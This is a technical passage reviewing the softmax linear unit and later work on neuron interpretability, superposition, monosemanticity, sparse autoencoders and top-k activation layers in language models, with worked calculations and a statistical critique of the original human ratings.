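The softmax linear unit combines lateral inhibition, approximate sparsity and faster-than-linear growth. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the function with the first three inputs in the table, rounding the outputs to (2, 0, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

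| Pre-activations | Softmax shares | SoLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) |

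With the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the two strong neurons reduce the two weak ones almost to zero. They also suppress each other, so each outputs 1.91 instead of the 3.79 it would output if the other three were at zero.

The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are meant to contrast a feature on one neuron with a feature spread over four, but the first vector is twice as long as the second. Replacing (1, 1, 1, 1) with (2, 2, 2, 2) makes the comparison fair, because both vectors then have length 4. SoLU shortens (4, 0, 0, 0) by 5%, to 3.79, and (2, 2, 2, 2) by 75%, to 1. GELU shortens (2, 2, 2, 2) by only 2%.

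Language models have far more than four neurons per layer. The six-layer SoLU model that Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Neuron to Graph* has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one neuron in such a layer has a pre-activation of 4 and all the others are at zero, its share is only 1.7% and its output is 0.07. Spreading the same feature over four neurons gives an output of length 0.0095, so concentrating it in one neuron makes the output about seven times as large, compared with four times in the small example. Both outputs are tiny, and the neuron needs a pre-activation of about 8 to get half of the layer's total share. Doubling its pre-activation from 4 to 8 multiplies its output by 56, so SoLU makes the scale of a layer's output vary greatly.

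### The cost of SoLU and the added layer norm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. At that rate, a SoLU model with 10 billion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 5 to 7 billion.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a model that cannot share neurons between features has to give some features up. However, the unstable scale of SoLU's output might also make training harder. It was the problem of scale that led them to try an extra layer norm after SoLU:

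f(x) = LN(x · softmax(x))

The layer norm eliminated the loss in performance. The researchers later concluded that it did so at least partly by amplifying features that SoLU had suppressed. They inspected SoLU's outputs before the layer norm, but the rest of the model receives the values after it.

The main comparison used models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the one before. The two versions of each model differed only in the activation function and its layer norm. In the larger models, which ran on several processors, each processor applied the softmax only to its own neurons. Informal tests suggested that this made little difference.

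"Softmax Linear Units" converts small differences in loss into differences in model size to make them easier to interpret. If a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters reaches the loss expected of a standard model with 2 billion, its effective size is 2 times its real size. Every SoLU model's effective size was within 5% of its real size, and the largest model's was 1.01 times its real size. In most cases, the losses of the SoLU and standard models differed by at most about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.01 means that one model typically gives the correct next token about 1% more probability than the other.

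Similar overall loss could conceal a weakness at particular tasks, so they also ran seven standard tests:

- **LAMBADA**, which asks for the last word of a passage
- **HellaSwag**, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text
- **ARC** and **OpenBookQA**, which contain school science questions
- **MMLU**, which contains exam questions from many subjects
- **TriviaQA**, which tests factual knowledge
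- **Arithmetic**

SoLU and standard models had similar results on most tests and neither had a consistent advantage, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and standard models at TriviaQA. Nobody tuned the training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly underrate it. The softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

This parity matters because training the largest models costs millions of dollars, and companies are unlikely to adopt a more readable design if they have to pay millions more for the same performance. It also makes the comparison of neurons cleaner, because a weaker model might have more readable neurons simply by representing fewer or simpler features.

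GELU and SoLU models can perform equally well and still work differently internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared three- and four-layer GELU and SoLU models by connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a trainable linear map, as Godfrey and colleagues did with image classifiers. Connecting early SoLU layers to later GELU layers raised the loss more than the reverse at every layer tested, although tests on ordinary tasks did not easily reveal a difference. The activation function therefore changed what the early layers pass on. But the connection was in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so this experiment cannot show which model has the more readable neurons.

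### How the raters judged a neuron

Thoroughly investigating a single neuron can take weeks. Researchers devoted two papers to a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image model. So Elhage and colleagues settled for a quick human inspection of each neuron.

They used models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each size, they drew 60 random neurons from the standard model and 60 from the SoLU model, 600 in all. They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra layer norm but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes, and drew another 60 neurons from it.

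For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly. Red highlighting marked the tokens that activated it, with the shade showing how strongly. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

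Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. Elhage had also trained the SoLU models. The raters saw the neurons in random order, without labels showing which model each came from. This protects against deliberate or unconscious favouritism, as long as SoLU neurons do not look recognisably different.

A rater may fail to spot a neuron's simple rule in two minutes, or may see a rule that a closer look would disprove. The raters also saw no counterexamples except those that happened to be in the same snippets. Suppose a neuron fires on "apple" in recipes but not in news about the computer company. Its strongest snippets would all be recipes, and a rater could conclude that it detects the word "apple" in general.

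### Results at each size

In the four smaller models, raters marked about 35% of the standard neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. The 16-layer model with only the extra layer norm scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models of the same size.

With only 60 neurons per group, some of these differences could be due to chance. If each rating is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 60% is

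√(0.35 · 0.65 / 60 + 0.60 · 0.40 / 60) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily arise by chance.

| Comparison | Neurons per group | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the smaller sizes, 35% against 60% | 60 | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| The four smaller sizes together | 240 | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 64 layers, 33% against 42% | 60 | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
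| 16 layers, standard model against layer norm only | 60 | about 13 | 8.9 | 1.5 |

A 25-point gap is fairly clear at a single size, and four such gaps in a row are very unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers, the 9-point gap is about 25 neurons against 20. The true difference could plausibly range from 8 points in favour of the standard model to 26 points in favour of SoLU, so the experiment neither shows that SoLU helps at this size nor rules out a benefit as large as in the smaller models.

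Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp drop in the benefit at around 50 billion parameters, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The gap fell by 16 points, from 25 to 9, with a standard error of about 10 points. The share of interpretable SoLU neurons fell from about 60% to 42%, a more convincing change at 2.5 standard errors.

They suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, and report an informal impression that the 64-layer model did this. But more sophisticated concepts should have made the standard model's neurons harder to read too, and those neurons' score hardly changed. They also mention the possibility that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect. They would have needed about 230 neurons from each version, taking 8 to 15 hours to rate in total, to distinguish a 9-point gap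 from zero at two standard errors.

The result for the layer norm alone is also uncertain. Its score is halfway between the other two, which fits the authors' suggestion that the layer norm provides some of the benefit, but it is less than two standard errors from either. The layer norm might therefore account for most of the improvement at 16 layers or none.

These standard errors reflect only which neurons were sampled, not variation between training runs, because there was only one trained model of each kind at each size. Jermyn and colleagues found in toy networks that models with the same loss can differ greatly in how many monosemantic neurons they have. A lucky training run is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the gap was consistent across four sizes, but it could explain the results for the 64-layer models and for the layer norm alone. The models also shared one dataset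 and one basic architecture, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that SoLU's effect might depend on either.

### Disagreement between the raters

One rater marked about 20% of the standard neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable.

After learning which neurons came from which model, Elhage and colleagues discussed the disagreement. They had the impression that the first rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. They suggest that a stricter definition of interpretability might show a larger effect, but do not put much weight on this.

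Another possible explanation is that SoLU makes weak activations harder to see. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 4 on one token and 1 on another. GELU outputs 4.00 and 0.84, so the second token would have a light but visible highlight. If the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, SoLU's outputs differ by a factor of 80, and the second token would look blank. A rater who objects to weak, unrelated activations would reject many GELU neurons but few SoLU neurons, even if the two models had learned the same weights.

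Some of the 25-point gain may therefore come from how SoLU displays a neuron's response rather than from what the neuron has learned to detect. One could test this by applying SoLU to the standard model's pre-activations for display only. If raters then found the standard neurons much more readable, the gain would be weak evidence that SoLU changes what neurons learn. None of the 660 neurons came from such a control.

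*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring how consistently people interpret the same unit, for example with Cohen's kappa. This statistic compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Elhage and colleagues give each rater's overall percentages, which are not enough to tell whether the raters agreed on individual neurons. If two raters judged the same standard neurons and marked 20% and 40% of them as interpretable, they would agree on 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 56% of the neurons by chance. They could agree on at most 80%, if the stricter rater accepted only neurons that the other also accepted. That would give κ = 0.24/0.44 ≈ 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

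Some informal claims went further than the ratings. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a companion video described the two kinds of neurons as "just night and day different to look at", a judgment everyone on the team had reached independently. The post's author found this less careful than the paper and wanted the experiment repeated with a larger sample.

### Neurons found in the SoLU models

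Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models without a fixed procedure or a comparison with standard models. They say most of their findings were things they had been unable to find before.

In the one-layer model, a neuron seems to fire specifically on base64 text. This can also be checked without the activating text, because in a one-layer model a neuron's output goes almost directly to the scores for each possible next token. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the model's final weight matrix therefore shows which tokens it makes more likely. This neuron raises the scores of mixed-case strings that rarely occur in words and lowers those of common English words. Both its input and its effect are consistent with predicting more base64 after base64 text.

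Bricken and colleagues later studied a one-layer ReLU model and found no comparable neuron. They found a base64 feature using a sparse autoencoder, but the most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The contrast is suggestive, but the two models also differed in training data and other details, so the activation function may not be the cause.

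Neurons in the early layers of the larger models often combine tokens into meaningful words or distinguish between uses of the same token. Three neurons respond to "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none to the English word. Others distinguish between the character "<" in Python code, in chat logs and in web pages. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the early layers of standard models despite considerable effort, and they consider early layers the area where SoLU helped most.

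Late layers often contain neurons that help complete words. One fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", the next piece of "nappies". Neurons in middle layers tend to respond to more abstract properties. For example, one fires on numbers only when they count people.

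Some neurons became more specialised as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger model had several, each for a particular hexadecimal character. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because raters may find a narrow rule harder to guess than a broad one, even when both neurons have a single meaning.

These examples show that some neurons in SoLU models appear to have clear roles, but not how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose which ones to describe. Elhage and colleagues say they would not defend most of their interpretations with much confidence.

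### What the strongest activations leave out

Quick inspection can miss most of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron activates at 8 to 10 on base64 text, which makes up one token in 10,000, and at 2 to 5 on French text, which makes up one in 100. Its 20 strongest snippets would all contain base64, so it would pass the test even though 99% of the tokens that activate it would be French.

The strongest examples also depend on which texts researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose strongest examples in one dataset suggested that it responded to song titles. In another dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, its strongest examples were unrelated to song titles. The paper recommends using several datasets, but searching each one for the strongest examples would still miss a neuron's weaker responses.

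Later work on SoLU models had the same limitation. Foote and colleagues built an automatic tool that turns each neuron's activating texts into a small graph of the tokens and contexts that trigger the neuron. They chose a SoLU model because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret. For each neuron, they built the graph from 10 of its 20 strongest examples and tested it on the other 10, counting the neuron as active only above half its maximum activation. The test could therefore confirm that a graph describes strong activations correctly, but not detect a second meaning at lower ones.

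The ratings support the claim that more SoLU neurons have a recognisable theme when they fire strongly. Foote and colleagues make the broader claim that SoLU models have more neurons that represent a single feature, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise lists increased monosemanticity as SoLU's benefit.

Bricken and colleagues designed a later rating to avoid this weakness. They divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from across the range and scored each interval separately. A blinded rater, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. The scores also reflected whether a unit's effect on the next token fitted the explanation. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, well above the score of about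 8 at which intervals seemed clearly interpretable. All the neurons came from the one-layer ReLU model, so this rating does not show how SoLU neurons would have scored.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test. They had hoped a neuron with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when researchers optimise models to have clean strong activations. A clear theme at strong activations may still show that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others, but they no longer think it is a good guide for designing models with monosemantic neurons.

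## Layer norm after the softmax linear unit and the return of superposition

The layer norm that restored SoLU's performance also undoes much of SoLU's effect on the rest of the model, as Elhage and colleagues show with a short calculation. Their models may therefore have recovered their performance by using superposition again.

### How the denominator cancels

SoLU divides every neuron's value of xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) by the same positive sum. Because layer norm removes overall scale, it makes this division irrelevant:

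LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The sum in the denominator is the only part of SoLU that makes neurons compete, and the layer norm that follows cancels it. A model trained with x · exp(x), which acts on each neuron separately, would therefore behave identically. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train such a model and then switch to SoLU to examine the neurons.

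The table follows a feature spread over four neurons, a feature concentrated on one, and the sum of the two.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | Length | After layer norm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | 0.63 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.02, −0.002) | 4.89 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

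SoLU makes the spread feature six times shorter than the concentrated one, but layer norm gives both a length of 2. With n neurons, the length after layer norm is always √n. The difference in length between the two inputs doesn't affect the comparison, since (2, −2, 2, −2), which is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), also becomes (1, −1, 1, −1).

Layer norm undoes only part of the softmax linear unit's effect. It preserves the relative gaps between neurons, so the exponential still favours the strongest neurons in a layer. Layer norm also creates some competition. If a second neuron rises to 4 as well, the first neuron's final output falls from 1.73 to 1.

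### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with neurons and dominate the layer's output whenever they are present. Second-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present, because layer norm then scales them up.

The table shows how this could work. When the spread feature occurs alone, the third neuron's final output is 2 higher than the second's. When the concentrated feature is also present, the difference is only 0.01.

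The two tiers would also explain how readable neurons and superposition can coexist. In SoLU's outputs, the first neuron is at 3.79 for the concentrated feature and 0.44 for the spread one, so the second response looks negligible. But after layer norm, the next weight matrix receives 1.73 and 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore call SoLU a double-edged sword. It makes some features easier to read but may make others harder to study than in an ordinary model, and anyone who looks only at SoLU's outputs could wrongly believe they have understood everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features than before.

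### Neurons before and after layer norm

To test the hypothesis, Elhage and colleagues collected texts that activated a neuron at many levels, not just the strongest, and compared its activations before and after layer norm. They had the strong impression that seemingly interpretable neurons responded to many more unrelated things after layer norm, especially at low activations.

One author then looked more closely at a single neuron, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples, some from before layer norm and some from after, by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after layer norm.

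The author knew which examples came from which side, and the paper warns that this may have biased him, though the effect seemed too striking to dismiss. He also examined only one neuron, which is a larger problem. When no strong feature is present, layer norm amplifies whatever is in the layer, whether it is a useful feature or noise. The count is therefore good evidence that unrelated activity reaches the next weight matrix, but not that the model uses it. One could test whether the model does by setting the weak activations to zero before the layer norm and measuring how much the loss rises.

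### Did superposition restore the performance?

SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller, but this loss disappeared once layer norm again let through features spread across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this recovery the first real, "albeit circumstantial", evidence for preferring the superposition hypothesis to other explanations of polysemanticity.

But layer norm also fixes the unstable scale of SoLU's output. In the previous section's example of one active neuron among 3,072, doubling the pre-activation multiplied the SoLU output by 56. After layer norm, the output is about 55 both before and after the doubling. Layer norm therefore stabilises the scale even for a feature on a single neuron, without superposition. The greater harm to larger models is also inconclusive, since wider layers divide the softmax among more neurons.

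*A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar recovery in a small translation model. The model's MLP blocks used a plain softmax instead of ReLU, without SoLU's multiplication by x.

| Activation function | Translation score (BLEU) | Variance of block output ÷ variance of residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 34.22 | 0.27 |
| Softmax | 33.08 | 0.01 |
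| Softmax with layer norm | 34.21 | 0.34 |

They attribute the drop to scale, arguing that the softmax made the blocks' outputs too small relative to the residual stream to have much effect. However, their layer norm comes after the down-projection, and a common divisor passes unchanged through a matrix multiplication, so the layer norm cancels the softmax denominator here too. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of a better scale from the benefit of letting through features spread across neurons.

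Shen and colleagues also found that, even with layer norm, softmax did worse than ReLU at 3,072 or 4,096 neurons. In the softmax layers, the top 0.2% of neurons accounted for more than 85% of the total activation. This fits the idea that models need to use many neurons at once, but Shen and colleagues also suggest that most neurons receive too weak a training signal to learn anything useful.

A layer norm in the same position helps even without a softmax to counteract. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added one after GELU, along with three other changes, in a language model with 125 million parameters. Removing only this layer norm raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 15.88 to 16.14. They attribute the benefit to changes in the size of the gradients, which training uses to adjust weights. In ordinary transformers of this type, the early layers receive much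 larger gradients than the later ones, and the added operations narrow the gap.

The rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.016 nats. Elhage and colleagues equate a 5% change in effective model size with roughly 0.01 nats, so a model 30–50% smaller would have a loss about 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. The ordinary benefit of layer norm would therefore account for between a tenth and a quarter of SoLU's recovery. This estimate is rough because the models and data differ, and it may be too low because SoLU has a much worse scaling problem than GELU.

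The same figure casts some doubt on the claim that SoLU doesn't reduce performance. The main comparison was between a SoLU model with the extra layer norm and a standard model without it. If the layer norm would also have improved the standard model by 0.016 nats, then SoLU itself reduces performance by as much as shrinking the model by about 8%, and the comparison hides this. Elhage and colleagues report the ratings but not the loss for their 16-layer model with only the extra layer norm.

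Spread features can certainly pass through the layer norm, and the "left" and "right" neuron makes it likely that something unrelated does. It remains unclear whether this restored performance. A better test would keep the scale fixed while blocking weak activations, which is closer to what top-k activation functions do.

### Do better models need polysemantic neurons?

If superposition helps models, discouraging monosemantic neurons might improve them. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, go further and propose that a decline in monosemantic neurons is a key reason larger models perform better. Part of their evidence is that switching off a neuron for French text raised the loss on French less in larger models. But a larger model may instead have several neurons for French, each with a single meaning.

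They score how monosemantic a neuron is on a given input by how far its activation z is from its usual value:

φ(z) = (z − mean)² / variance

If a neuron's activations have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, an activation of 7 scores (7 − 1)²/4 = 9. The score φ is high for any rare, strong response, regardless of how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron that responds to both base64 and Korean text could score as high as one that responds only to base64.

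To discourage such neurons, Wang and colleagues hide their activations from the next layer during training. Suppose a neuron usually outputs 1 but outputs 7 for pictures of cats. The next layer receives 1 for these pictures too, and suppose training pushes this number up to 2. If the method subtracted a fixed 6, this push would raise the neuron's own output to 8. Instead, the method passes on 8 − z, where z is the neuron's output. This is also 1 when z = 7, but the same push now lowers z to 6.

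The method slightly raised the language model BERT's average score on a set of language tests, from 79.6 to 80.2, and improved three image classifiers by at most 0.2 percentage points before further tuning. In these runs, the method inhibited only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch of training data.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link with model size. They used a different indirect measure, taken from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*: the length of a neuron's input weight vector multiplied by its bias. By this measure, the Pythia language model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the one with 1 billion was less monosemantic than the one with 1.4 billion. The larger versions of GPT-2 were more monosemantic than the medium one.

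They also argued that monosemanticity should be encouraged. Training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the activations for different inputs less alike, which they took as a sign of greater monosemanticity. A penalty that strengthened this effect raised the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable on a toxicity test from 44% to 56% for Llama 2, but only from 56% to 57% for the newer Llama 3.

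However, this measure cannot detect whether features line up with neurons. In the opening section's example, rotating the directions for French and football text made both neurons polysemantic but kept the directions at right angles, so the measure would be the same before and after. Also, for the Llama models, Yan and colleagues measured the linear values before multiplication by the gate, not the neurons' full activations.

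Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, responded with more evidence for their score. It was higher for neurons already identified as monosemantic using labelled data, and it declined as Pythia models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then trained three Pythia models from scratch for a tenth of the usual number of steps, penalizing the 2% of units with the highest scores in two middle layers.

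With no examples in the prompt, the largest model averaged 57.5% accuracy on three tests when trained with the penalty and 56.4% with ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, reached 56.9%. For the model with 410 million parameters, dropout and the penalty scored the same. On one of the tests, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so small differences there mean little. Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks, where no activation function distinguishes the axes from other directions.

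Neither side shows how the number of meanings per neuron affects performance, because neither measures that number. Their training methods may also help for other reasons, such as preventing a model from relying too heavily on a few units.

### Why a single active neuron can have several meanings

Bricken and colleagues initially expected a model without superposition to perform much worse but have monosemantic neurons. They thought it would be valuable for research even if it was impractical to use. Their experiments with only one active neuron at a time changed their minds, and they use a small example to explain why.

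Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct next token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. On the other three quarters of texts, it can only give each remaining token a probability of 1/3, so the average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the options to two tokens and give each a probability of 1/2, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

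A neuron that is on half the time gives the model more information than one that is on a quarter of the time. The advantage grows when features greatly outnumber neurons. With 16 features and four neurons, and exactly one neuron active at a time, assigning one feature to each of three neurons and the other 13 to the fourth would give a loss of 13/16 · ln 13 ≈ 2.08. Assigning four features to each neuron lowers the loss to ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

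The result depends on how common the features are. In the one-neuron example, firing on A alone gives the lower loss if A appears in more than 40% of texts and the others share the rest equally, but few features of language are that common.

The choice of loss also matters. The model could instead learn to output 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others by minimising the squared error.

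| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error | Squared error if A's output counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

With squared error, the two solutions are equally good, but the monosemantic one is better if A matters more than the other features. Bricken and colleagues make the same general point and conclude that the problem is specific to losses such as cross-entropy.

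The argument is a strong objection to relying on sparsity alone, but the example assumes that neurons are scarce. With one neuron for each of the four features, the model could predict every token perfectly, and the incentive for features to share neurons would disappear. The argument therefore does not rule out monosemantic neurons in a model with enough neurons.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

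A sparse autoencoder avoids both difficulties because it trains on squared error and can have as many units as researchers need without making the language model larger. It keeps the idea of sparse activation but applies it outside the language model.

Bricken and colleagues first tried several established methods for finding sparse combinations of directions. They chose the autoencoder partly because it could handle large amounts of data, and trained it on 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that the older methods, which search repeatedly for the best combination, might be too powerful and find features that the model itself could not extract from its activations. An autoencoder works much like an MLP layer, so it is less likely to find features the model cannot use.

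### Later uses of SoLU models

SoLU models remained useful for testing interpretability tools. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 MLP neurons in a six-layer SoLU model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. They measured how well each graph predicted where its neuron fired, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of firings the graph caught. The average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A list of the tokens that had activated each neuron scored 0.53 and 0.27 in the same layers.

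Foote and colleagues also used the graphs to search the model, and found one neuron that seemed to respond to repeated sequences of any kind, such as the second "ab" in "ab … ab". Among about 170 million possible pairs of neurons, they found 60 whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%, including one pair in different layers with identical graphs. They suggest that superposition may have spread a feature over several neurons, or that dropout during training may have encouraged duplicates. Another neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, so SoLU had not made this neuron monosemantic even at strong activations.

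Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) describe two public neuron browsers, Neuroscope and DeepDecipher, that cover the same 25 models, including small SoLU and GELU models and several versions of GPT-2 and Pythia. Neuroscope shows the 20 texts that activate each neuron most, chosen from 1.7 to 9 billion tokens depending on the model's training data. DeepDecipher adds a search function and the graphs for the six-layer SoLU model. Searching that model for "apple" finds eight neurons. Five respond to the company, two respond to the fruit, and one is ambiguous.

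Garde and colleagues caution that all these tools rely on the strongest activations. In a SoLU model, the tools therefore leave out the weak activations where second-tier features would be. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) extends the use of SoLU to image models, combining it with normalization in small convolutional networks. If the softmax and the normalization cover the same units, the normalization cancels the softmax denominator in these networks too.

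## Winner-take-all and top-k layers before language models

SoLU shrinks smaller activations but does not set them to zero, so a layer norm can amplify them again. Winner-take-all and top-k layers set them to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot recover the information they held. Researchers were training image networks with such layers about a decade before SoLU, but few did so to make neurons easier to interpret. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes that much of the earlier work aimed at efficiency.

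### Three kinds of hard competition

In local winner-take-all, the neurons of a layer form fixed blocks, and only the neuron with the largest pre-activation in each block passes its value on. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues proposed this in *Compete to Compute* in 2013. Their layer has no other nonlinearity, so a winning neuron's output can be negative.

*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley et al., 2013) introduced a layer that also takes the largest value in each block but outputs only that value, so the next layer gets no information about which neuron produced it. Global top-k selects the k largest values across the whole layer instead of within blocks.

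The table applies all three to the pre-activations (2, 5, −3, −1, 4, 3, 0.5, 1).

| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 5, 0, 0, 4, 3, 0.5, 1) |
| Local winner-take-all, blocks of two | (0, 5, 0, −1, 4, 0, 0, 1) |
| Maxout, blocks of two | (5, −1, 4, 1) |
| Top-k, k = 4 | (2, 5, 0, 0, 4, 3, 0, 0) |

In this example, local winner-take-all and top-k leave different sets of four neurons active. Local winner-take-all drops the 3 because its neighbour is at 4, and keeps the −1 because its neighbour is at −3.

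Maxout can combine two monosemantic neurons into one polysemantic output. If one neuron in a maxout block detects cats and the other detects cars, the block's output means "cat or car". Local winner-take-all keeps the two neurons' outputs separate, but it cannot pass both on when a picture contains a cat and a car. It also selects a winner in every block for every input, so in a block of two, at least one neuron must win on half the inputs or more, which is far more often than most features occur.

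### When top-k selects the right neurons

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that top-k can identify exactly which features are present. Suppose an input is the sum of k features with strengths z₁ ≥ … ≥ zₖ > 0, and each neuron's input weights match one feature's direction, with length 1. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions. The k largest pre-activations then belong to the right neurons if

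kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

If a neuron's feature is present, its pre-activation is at least zₖ − kμz₁, because the other features can reduce it by at most kμz₁. If the feature is absent, the pre-activation is at most kμz₁. With an overlap of 0.1 and equal strengths, the guarantee holds for up to five features at once. If the weakest feature is half as strong as the strongest, it holds for only two.

Under these conditions each neuron is active only when its own feature is present. But the proof assumes one neuron per feature, weights that are already correct, and exactly k features in the input. When fewer than k are present, top-k still selects k neurons, and the extra ones respond only because their weights overlap with the features that are present.

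### Why some neurons never win

During training, the gradient of a neuron's output with respect to its pre-activation is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. In the table's local winner-take-all layer, training on this input would adjust the input weights of only the second, fourth, fifth and eighth neurons. Each neuron learns only from the inputs it wins, which is a reason to expect neurons to specialise.

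Neurons can also die in these layers because only the winners learn. A neuron that never wins can start winning only if the others change. When Makhzani and Frey set k to 15 on images of handwritten digits, some neurons won on groups of training images in the first few passes and kept being reinforced, while others stopped learning. When neurons die, fewer live ones are left to share the features.

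Makhzani and Frey's remedy was to anneal k, lowering it steadily from 100 to 15 over the first half of training and then holding it there. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, began with every neuron active. They also subtracted the (k+1)-th largest value from the k values they kept, so a neuron that enters the top k starts from zero instead of jumping to its full value. In the example with k = 4, the fifth-largest value is 1, so the output becomes (1, 4, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0).

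Annealing did not keep all the neurons active, because optimizers that use momentum, a running average of past gradients, keep moving a neuron's weights after it stops winning. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, if the last step before the neuron stopped winning moved a weight by 1 unit, later steps move it by 0.9, 0.81 and so on, or 9 more units in total. Bricken, Davies and colleagues call this stale momentum and avoided it by training without momentum.

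Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, instead boosted neurons that rarely win. Their layer multiplies each pre-activation by

bᵢ = exp(β(k/n − dᵢ))

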